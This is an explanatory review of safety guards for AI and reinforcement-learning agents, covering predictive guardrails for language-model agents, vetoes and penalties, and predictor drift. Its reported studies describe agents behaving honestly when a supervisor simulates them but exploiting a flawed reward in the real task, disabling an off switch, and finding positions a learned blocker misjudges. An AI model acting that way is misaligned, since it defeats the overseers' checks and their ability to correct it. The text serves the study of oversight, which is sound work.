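DreamGuard, the guard from Lin and colleagues that returns PASS, HOLD or BLOCK, predicts numbers instead of text. A small recurrent network keeps a running summary of the agent's steps and predicts what that summary will be after the proposed action. DreamGuard uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up.

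The labels for the second score resemble a fear radius with a gradual edge. The target is 1 for the first hazardous step and the step just before it, 0.51 two steps before the hazard, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for all earlier steps. A running average of recent scores then lets weak signals accumulate. On SafetyDrift, a test in which harmless-looking steps add up to a violation, DreamGuard's early alarms came 3.6 steps before the hazard on average, so some must have come at least four steps before it, where the training target is 0.

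Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on separate SafetyDrift runs, then used the same thresholds on three other tests. They also ran SafePred on all four:

| Test | Unsafe runs caught, DreamGuard | Safe runs flagged, DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught, SafePred | Safe runs flagged, SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
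| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's false alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on the test it was trained for. Llama Guard 4, a general content classifier that doesn't look ahead, caught 67.4% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo and flagged only 6.3% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating DreamGuard with data from each new setting. The SafetyDrift result may also be imprecise, because its percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 safe runs, where a single false alarm would be 3.7%.

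SafePred did worse than random guessing on SafetyDrift, flagging a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe ones. These results don't necessarily contradict the 4.5% false alarm rate that Chen and colleagues reported, because that rate is per step rather than per run. At 4.5% per step, about 45% of runs with 13 independent steps would have at least one false alarm. The low catch rate is harder to explain. In Lin and colleagues' live test, the agent finished 35 of 52 harmless tasks with SafePred and 49 without a guard.

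Learning how runs usually unfold seems to help DreamGuard avoid false alarms. When Lin and colleagues trained the network only to recognise risk, it flagged 92% of the safe runs in ASSE-Security. Without the score for accumulating danger, it flagged 25%. The full system takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred on the same tests.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model as a guard called Vanguard. Given an unfinished run, Vanguard first summarizes what is likely to happen and then uses the summary to judge whether the run is safe. Half the training reward for a summary depends on how well it matches what happened next, and the other half on whether it leads to the right verdict. The training data are 75,180 examples from simulated runs, with labels from GPT-5.5.

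On four tests, attacks or unsafe plans succeeded on average 7.1% of the time with Vanguard, 39.7% without a guard, and 23.0% with six other defences. The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice risks in long plans. Vanguard cut the rate there from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best of the other defences cut it to 32.3%.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the summaries matter. When the trained guard gave its verdict without writing a summary, the average attack success rate on three of the tests rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and the agent's completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks dropped from 68% to 56%. When they gave the guard a summary of the true future, the attack success rate fell to 5.2%. In this system, the content of the prediction appears to improve both safety and usefulness.

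### A direct test of three levels of reliance

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models as agents at three levels of reliance on prediction. With no prediction, the agent acted on its own judgement. With optional prediction, it could consult a world model and ignore the answer. With enforced prediction, a guard checked each eligible action and, if the predicted risk was too high, blocked it and asked the agent for a revised one. The world model predicted risk the same way SafePred's does, and by default it was the same language model as the agent.

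The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a test of office-like workflows. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent uses tools, resources or information outside its permissions. The completion score gives partial credit.

| Acting model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
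| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforced prediction raised the safety score of all four models, by 6.7 points on average, and lowered completion by 3.6 points on average. Optional prediction had no consistent effect. The second environment, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Here the safety columns give the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task and the test could confirm that it did so safely:

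| Acting model | Safe success: none | Safe success: optional | Safe success: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

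Only Gemini did better with enforced prediction. Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it had the option. In the digital tasks, Qwen's safety score without prediction ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across separate runs, so Gemini's 2.7-point gain there is only slightly larger than that 2-point range.

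Enforced prediction was also expensive because it used many more tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process and providers usually charge for. The average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without prediction and 850,000 with enforced prediction, more than six times as many. For household tasks, the number roughly tripled, from 45,000 to 141,000.

When consulting the world model was optional, agents did so in 25% to 47% of the digital runs. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues assessed. In one run, an agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report and received a risk score of zero. It took the score as confirmation and filed the report, which broke an access rule.

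### Accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions separately on recorded runs. Seven models predicted whether the current action, or a specific later one, would break a safety rule. The furthest action they predicted was the sixth in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks.

Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions after the first action, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Because most actions are safe, a predictor can miss most of the risky ones and still classify most actions correctly, as Qwen3Guard did on AgentDojo.

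Despite the overall decline, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly steady catch rate when it judged the later action directly. Giving predictors the full rules for the task could improve their catch rate. Simulating each step in between did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B did this for the sixth action, it was more accurate than when it judged the action directly, but it caught fewer risks.

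The test may also be stricter than a guard needs. If a predictor predicts a violation at the fourth action and it happens at the fifth, it is marked wrong on both actions, although its warning would still be useful. The labels come from a single recorded continuation, so the predictor also has to predict which of several reasonable actions the agent will choose.

### A high safety score for wrong predictions

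In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues swapped the predictor's warnings and all-clears before the guard used them. With Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

Most proposed actions in ordinary work are safe, so a guard with reversed predictions probably blocked nearly everything. An agent that can hardly act has few chances to break a rule. The other two models in the experiment showed the same pattern. GLM scored 87.4 for safety and 19.8 for completion, and Gemini scored 100.0 and 4.7. A designer who looked only at the safety scores would choose the reversed guard for all three models.

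Zhao and colleagues also replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the guard's original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the guard could still block the right actions. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, and completion fell to 71.9. The researchers take this as evidence that safety gains can persist when predictions are corrupted, but only the explanations were corrupted. The result suggests that Qwen needed the explanations to find an acceptable alternative, and it doesn't show that the verdicts were useless. Gemini did worse on both measures without meaningful explanations.

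A final version tested each proposed action instead of relying on prediction. It ran the action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and checked what happened before allowing it in the real environment.

| Acting model | Safety, predicted | Safety, sandbox | Completion, predicted | Completion, sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
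| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 |

Gemini gained 10 points of safety, so poor predictions had been limiting its safety. Qwen and GLM gained nothing. The sandbox shows the true result of one action, but not what the agent will do next. It also catches only problems that the available checks cover.

In one household run, a correct warning only delayed the unsafe action. The guard stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the guard estimated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

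### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Overblocking can't explain SafePred's gains in its own tests. Chen and colleagues also counted the tasks the agent completed without breaking any rule, so an agent that did nothing would score zero. That share rose from 51% to 96% on WASP and from 22% to 34% on OS-Harm. Most of the improvement came from short-term risks, such as planted instructions that are already on the screen when the guard decides. HarnessAudit instead penalises agents for exceeding their permissions during ordinary work, where there may be no suspicious text.

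The evidence for Vanguard is less complete. Xiong and colleagues report completion of harmless tasks only for AgentDojo, where it was 68% both with Vanguard and without a guard. For LPS-Bench, where the improvement was largest, they report only how often unsafe behaviour succeeded, so Vanguard could be overblocking there. This matters because, in one of their experiments, putting more weight on reaching the right verdict and less on matching the true future reduced the average success rate of attacks from 7.2% to 3.4%, but also reduced AgentDojo completion from 68% to 46%.

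Zhao and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose models that had been given instructions. They did not test Vanguard or DreamGuard, which were trained on thousands of labelled steps. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on an untrained predictor, but weaker evidence against specialised guards. However, Vanguard's and DreamGuard's developers chose the tests and ran the comparisons for their own guards.

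The two sides are closer on long horizons than they appear from their headline results. Xiong and colleagues also tested Vanguard when it could read only part of each run. The average attack success rate across three tests was 7.2% when it read the whole run, 17.5% when it read the first half, and 28.0% when it read the first quarter, compared with 43.2% without a guard. On LPS-Bench, the rate with only the first quarter was 49.8%, more than six times the rate with the full run. Early prediction prevented some harm, but much of the protection depended on evidence that appeared later.

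## How does an agent adapt to penalties and vetoes?

An agent that loses reward for flagged actions learns to stop proposing them. If a veto stops those actions instead, the agent may learn to ignore the veto, get around it or rely on it. Which of these happens depends on the learning algorithm and on what the training data record, because a veto can make the action that runs differ from the one the agent chose.

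### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, model an agent whose actions can be overridden as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. They add a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is the policy's probability of choosing a. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it also covers an overseer who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

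Suppose the parcel robot can take an inner route worth 6 points or a route along the edge. On the edge route it can drive fast for 10 points or slowly for 4, but a guard replaces "fast" with "slow" nine times out of ten. Choosing "fast" there earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 points on average, so the inner route is better.

If the training data record the executed action, each intervention counts as experience of driving slowly. The estimated value of "fast" then comes only from the times the agent actually drove fast, so it is 10. Q-learning, the method behind DQNs, values a state by its best action, so the agent values the edge route at 10 and takes it, as it would if there were no guard.

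Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa, a related method that values a state by the next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and it ignores the guard as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that runs, so it values the edge route at 4.6 and takes the inner route. If the robot ends up on the edge route anyway, empirical Sarsa still chooses "fast", because it accounts for later interventions but not for one in the current step. Evolution strategies, which try many variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most, account for both.

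Recording the chosen action changes the result for Q-learning. The algorithm then treats the guard as an ordinary part of the environment, so its estimate for "fast" falls to 4.6 and the robot takes the inner route. Q-learning can't treat the guard this way if the guard responds to the whole policy instead of the chosen action.

The proof that interventions don't affect what Q-learning learns assumes that the agent still sometimes carries out every action in every state. A guard that always blocked "fast" would break this assumption. The robot would never observe the reward for driving fast, and a neural network's estimate of it would be a guess.

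### An overseer that the agent can fool

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small game. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but has a 10% chance of getting the other. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest completion earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each. Whenever the agent gets the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

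Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in this table follow from the rules of the game:

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

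An agent that always chose the real task and completed it honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flawed reward in the real task. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can tell from the repeated aborts that the reward is flawed.

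Ignoring interventions isn't always desirable. In one grid game, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Q-learning can behave correctly in both games if designers record the action it chose in the whisky game and the action it executed in the off-switch game. The convergence proofs cover agents that keep a table of values, so agents with neural networks may behave less predictably.

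### Wrong credit and missing signals

In robotics, engineers often use a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, usually the nearest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect called action aliasing, in which many unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. Suppose a filter limits the parcel robot to 1 metre a second, and the best speed for its task is 0.8. Proposals of 1.5, 2 and 3 are all executed as 1. A critic that has learned this correctly gives them the same score, so lowering a proposal from 2 to 1.9 doesn't improve the score. The robot can go on proposing 2 and driving at 1, and never learn that 0.8 is better. An inaccurate critic may work better here, because its errors can happen to favour lower proposals.

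Engineers can instead treat the filter as part of the policy. The critic then scores only executed actions, and training calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed one. When the proposal is above the limit, a small change to it has no effect on the executed action, so the learning signal disappears again. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same under both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections that design could match or beat the other.

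Aliasing also inflates the scores of unsafe proposals. If a robot proposes driving straight at an obstacle and the filter steers it around, the proposal is scored on the outcome of the detour. That score correctly predicts what happens with the filter in place, but it is far too high if the filter is removed.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions, so the critic never has to score any others. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) also assigns the reward to the executed action, but it penalises the policy for proposing actions that the filter would have to correct. Without such a penalty, the policy might learn to propose unsafe actions that the critic scores highly but has never seen in training.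 Agents trained with this method committed no violations in two pole-balancing tasks and earned at least as much reward as unfiltered agents. On simulated running and walking robots, the method reduced violations only in some settings, partly because the filter's model of the robot was too inaccurate.

A hard override causes a more basic problem. Once a fallback controller takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy at all, so the outcome says little about how to improve it. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, therefore blend the two actions:

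executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · safe action

Here λ is a weight that rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes riskier. Suppose the robot proposes to drive at 2 metres a second, the safe action is to stop, and λ is 0.75. The robot then drives at 0.5 metres a second. A small change in the proposed speed changes the actual speed by a quarter as much, so the policy still receives a learning signal. The random variation that the agent uses to explore also shrinks to a quarter. In simulated control tasks, the method was about as safe as standard filters and performed as well as or better than other safe-learning methods. The learning signal still disappears in the most dangerous states, where λ reaches 1.

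*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) credits reward to the action the policy proposes and uses no safety penalty. The policy is trained with PPO, which makes a proposal more or less likely depending on the reward that followed, so no signal has to pass through the filter. In a simulation where a humanoid robot had to walk while avoiding a protected region, the method reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward an unfiltered policy earned.

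If the agent has a short list of possible actions, designers can avoid the mismatch by removing unsafe actions before it chooses. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that does this with a risk threshold. In a grid world with lava, agents restricted in this way earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations, while an unrestricted agent kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

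### When a filter costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent whose unsafe actions are blocked by a perfect filter can still earn as much reward as the best safe policy. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid catastrophe forever. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

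A perfect filter lets only safe actions run, so no policy behind it can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves alone, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The highest reward possible behind the filter is therefore the best safe policy's reward. If the learning algorithm gets within some small distance ε of that maximum, the filtered agent's reward is within ε of the best safe policy's.

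The result has several conditions:

- Every training episode starts in the safe set.
- Rewards are bounded, and the environment doesn't change over time.
- The filter is perfect and stays fixed.
- The same filter remains in place after training.
- The learning algorithm would converge in an ordinary environment of this kind.

The definition of safety is also strict. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set counts as unsafe, and if every action carries some small risk, there may be no safe set. A threshold chosen by weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm allows some risk by design, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

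The parcel robot example shows how the result fails when the guard makes errors. Suppose the guard now blocks "fast" every time. If fast driving along the edge is unsafe, the best safe plan is the inner route, worth 6 points, and training with the guard in place can find it. If fast driving is safe, the best safe plan is worth 10, but the false alarm keeps the robot at 6 however long it trains. If fast driving is unsafe but the guard allows it, the robot gets 10 points by driving fast and learns to do so every time. An agent trained only for reward therefore learns to repeat a dangerous action that the guard misses if the action yields a high reward, unless the accidents themselves reduce the reward enough.

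Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and follow a circle inside a wall in the other. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as standing still. It permitted no violations in five training runs per task. The second filter used a learned estimate of safety and permitted some violations, though fewer than two methods without a filter. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods, so the learned filter's errors reduced its reward little here. Zhang and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't guarantee *FAITH*'s safety, because its filter is learned.

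Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the result to games between two robots. If both players use perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. This guarantee does not cover an opponent willing to act unsafely. In a simulated contest between four-legged robots, their learned filters produced a higher win rate than eight other safe-learning methods.

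### Dependence on the filter

The perfect-filter result describes the agent and the filter together, so the agent itself doesn't have to learn anything about danger, and without a penalty it may have no reason to. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig measured this in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), using a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They trained some policies without a filter and others with both a filter and a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. They then tested every policy with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

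| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter so much that the drone could hardly fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10, the policy scored the same with and without the filter, and its score with the filter was less than 2% below that of the best setting. Without the filter, every policy, including those that scored well, broke the drone's limits, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

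The first row shows the opposite mismatch, where a policy trained without a filter lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added one. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. These models learn from demonstrations, and a filter's corrections can push the robot into situations the demonstrations don't cover. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations.

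Gadipudi and colleagues studied what causes the dependence by training teams of three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles. They removed the filter and tested each policy in 300 episodes. They also tested the same policies on teams of sixteen, in a space with two obstacles:

| Training behind the filter | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
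|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, a standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning plus imitation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| Imitation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |

Learning only from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the familiar setting, so wrong credit was probably the main cause there. It didn't help the larger teams. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions during training, so the policies had no experience of them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore generated artificial near-collision states, which no robot had to enter, and trained the policy to imitate the filter's action in each.

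In the settings they were trained in, the policies that combined implicit Q-learning with imitation and sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without the filter. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.2% per episode. Imitation copies the filter's decisions, including any false alarms, and it needs a filter that is reliable in states the agent has never visited. This filter used equations for the robots' motion, but a danger predictor trained only on the agent's own experience would have no data from those states.

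Agents don't always come to depend on a safety filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily at first but less and less as training went on. Early in training, the car still strayed so far from its path that episodes ended prematurely, so the agent's bad proposals lowered its reward despite the filter. This may be why the agent learned to propose better actions.

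An agent's dependence on a safety filter can even be useful if the filter will always be there. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that decide how long to wait before their next command. With a safety shield as the filter, they needed fewer commands than without one, because they could wait longer and rely on the shield to prevent accidents.

### Should each veto carry a penalty?

A penalty for each veto restores the difference in reward that aliasing removes. If the guard on the edge route blocks "fast" every time and the training data record the action the robot chose, "fast" and "slow" both earn 4 points. Even a small penalty for the veto then makes "slow" the better choice. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so the robot can also learn which way to adjust its proposals. For example, proposing 2 metres a second brings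 a larger penalty than proposing 1.5.

Markgraf and colleagues point out that the penalty also changes the objective, so the best policy under the penalty may no longer be the best safe policy. The λε bound for intrinsic fear limits the resulting loss, but the loss can still be large in a crowded environment. Gadipudi and colleagues compared SAC with CBF-RL, a method that adds penalties for corrections and for approaching obstacles too quickly. In the three-robot test without a filter, the penalties cut collisions from 98% to 44% of episodes, but the share of goals reached fell from 100% to 11%. Every route through the crossing passed close to something, so the robots could not reach their goals without being penalised.

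Penalties also make false alarms harder to correct. Suppose the guard wrongly blocks a safe shortcut. A robot that isn't penalized for vetoes may keep proposing the shortcut, so the log shows repeated blocks that an engineer can investigate. Once the engineer corrects the guard, the robot can use the shortcut immediately. A robot that is penalized for each veto stops proposing the shortcut, so correcting the guard has no effect until the robot happens to propose it again.

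Penalising alarms teaches the agent to avoid alarms, which it can sometimes do without avoiding danger. In the supervisor game, evolution strategies found a policy that exploited the flaw without ever triggering an intervention. The agent has less incentive to find such policies if vetoes aren't penalised, but an abort that reduces the agent's reward acts as a penalty even if the designers didn't intend one.

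Whether to penalise vetoed actions therefore depends on how accurate the filter is and whether it will stay in place. If it is accurate and permanent, a veto without a penalty preserves more of the agent's reward and leaves false alarms visible. If it could fail or be switched off, the agent needs to learn some caution itself. The drone results suggest that a moderate penalty can keep the agent functioning without its filter, with little loss of performance, but also show that the penalty can't replace the filter. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop attempting catastrophes, since a Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues trained behind a blocker kept doing so.

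## Why does the predictor lose accuracy as the policy changes?

A danger predictor learns from the behaviour of whatever agent produced its training data, and an agent that is still learning soon behaves differently. This policy shift causes errors in three ways. First, the agent reaches states that the training data doesn't contain. Second, the risk of a familiar state changes because the agent now acts differently after reaching it. Third, as the agent searches for reward, it is led to the dangerous actions that the predictor misses.

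### New states, changed risks and the search for reward

The parcel robot reached states outside its predictor's training data when it learned to drive three times as fast. Guard models trained on chat have a similar problem when they monitor language-model agents. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that general-purpose models beat specialised guard models on three tests of agent behaviour. It attributes this partly to the guards' training data, which are mostly single prompts and short conversations rather than long runs with tools. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), the content classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of the planted instructions in AgentDojo. It wrongly blocked 9% of safe cases in the first set and 10% in AgentDojo.

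A familiar state can also become safer or more dangerous as the policy changes. Suppose the robot is driving parallel to the edge, one metre away. With an early policy that steers erratically, it falls from there 20% of the time, and with a well-trained policy it falls 0.1% of the time. A predictor trained on the early runs still gives the state a score of 20% after the policy has improved, which is a false alarm. If the robot later learns to save time by cutting the next corner, and falls 5% of the time, a predictor trained on the careful runs gives a score of 0.1% and misses the danger.

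A policy's search for reward can make a predictor less accurate even if the predictor and the physical risks stay the same. Suppose the predictor misses 1% of dangerous shortcuts. If a robot tries 200 different ones, there is an 87% chance that the predictor misses at least one. If that shortcut saves time, the robot learns to take it on every trip. The predictor then misses nearly all of the robot's dangerous actions, although it would still catch 99% of dangerous shortcuts chosen at random.

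### The blocker that an agent learned to evade

Saunders and colleagues observed this kind of failure when they trained agents to play three Atari games behind a learned safeguard. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced every catastrophic action the agent proposed with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. They then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set its alarm threshold low enough to avoid misses, which meant more false alarms. The blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

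Agents were forbidden to enter the bottom of the screen in Pong or to shoot their own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. Agents with a blocker caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well, while agents with no safeguard caused more than 10,000 in each. A third group received penalties but had no blocker after the human phase ended. These agents kept causing catastrophes at a low rate, even in Pong, where the penalty was larger than any available reward.

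Road Runner was harder. The player runs from a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on level 1. Agents in this game often learn to die on purpose at a moment that lets them repeat part of level 1, where they score more points than on level 2. The blocker prevented the usual version of this strategy, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the blocker failed to recognise the danger because this position looks unlike the others.

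They then checked the 20,000 frames in the blocker's training set, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it:

| Safeguard in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Average frames between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The first blocker's average death rate makes it look better than it was at the end, when the agent was dying almost as often as it did with no blocker. Relabelling worked, which suggests that bad labels contributed to the failure, along with the unfamiliar position. The retrained blocker's death rate of 0.0001 per frame still means about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames. An even earlier blocker had failed in the same way, after the agent found different images that the blocker misjudged.

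The Pong blocker did not have this weakness. Saunders and colleagues tested it on agents with other network designs, an agent with a different learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. Pong is probably easier because the danger depends only on where the paddle is, so a new strategy can't make the catastrophe look different.

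The Pong agent's policy kept changing even after it had mastered the game. To find out why it still attempted catastrophes, Saunders and colleagues varied whether it was still learning and whether it chose actions at random according to its policy or always took the most likely one:

| Choice of action | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.012 |
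| Most likely | Yes | 0.079 |
| Random | No | 0.003 |
| Most likely | No | 0 |

When the agent always took its most likely action while still learning, it attempted catastrophic actions more often, so chance alone did not cause the attempts. Switching off learning reduced them, which suggests that the agent was forgetting what it had learned. The trained policy's probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. Engineers who remove a predictor once the agent seems safe may therefore need it again later.

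### Safer agents supply fewer examples of danger

Retraining the predictor on new behaviour requires new examples of danger, which become scarce as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labelling time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the blocker needed 120 catastrophic examples to learn about the forbidden zone, a single strip of the screen. A person took 0.8 seconds to review each observation, and there were 166 observations for every catastrophic one, so collecting the examples would take about four hours. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and the ratio had risen to about 100,000 to 1. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days of continuous review.

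Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time to label. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge they could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames.

An agent that learns faster can take up more of the person's time, because it soon stops producing the catastrophes that the predictor learns from. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early on, perhaps after practising in a simulation. They also suggest calling the person back only when the agent nears an unfamiliar region. This saves time, but the system that decides when to call must detect every new danger.

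### The shift term for intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues extend their bound on the reward lost under intrinsic fear to a policy that keeps changing. When a fear model learns from one policy's states and then shapes the next policy, the bound gains an extra term:

λ/(1 − γₚ) · Σ |ω′(s) − ω(s)|

Here λ is the fear factor, γₚ is the discount factor used for planning, and ω(s) and ω′(s) are the shares of time that the old and new policies spend in state s. The sum is over all states, or becomes an integral if they are continuous. If the robot used to split its time equally between two aisles and now spends 40% in one and 60% in the other, the sum is 0.2. With λ = 0.5 and γₚ = 0.99, the extra term is 10, which makes the bound uninformative.

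The derivation appears to require a further factor of 1 − γ, which multiplies the bound's other error term. If that factor is included and γₚ equals γ, the extra term is only 0.1.

Lipton and colleagues expect the shift to shrink as successive fear models become more alike. This is plausible if the policy changes gradually, but a small change in the scores can make an agent switch to an entirely different route. If the old and new routes have no states in common, the sum is 2, its maximum.

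### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback in general. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A danger predictor usually makes the predicted outcome less likely, because the agent avoids places with high scores or slows down in them.

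Suppose a predictor estimates the accident rate in an aisle, and a robot drives more slowly when the estimate is higher. When the estimate is zero, the robot drives at full speed and has an accident on 10% of its trips. Each percentage point added to the estimate lowers the actual rate by half a point. Each retraining sets the estimate to the actual rate under the previous estimate, so the estimates go from 0% to 10%, 5%, 7.5% and 6.25%, and eventually settle at about 6.7%. If each added point lowers the actual rate by a full point instead, the estimates keep alternating between 10% and 0%.

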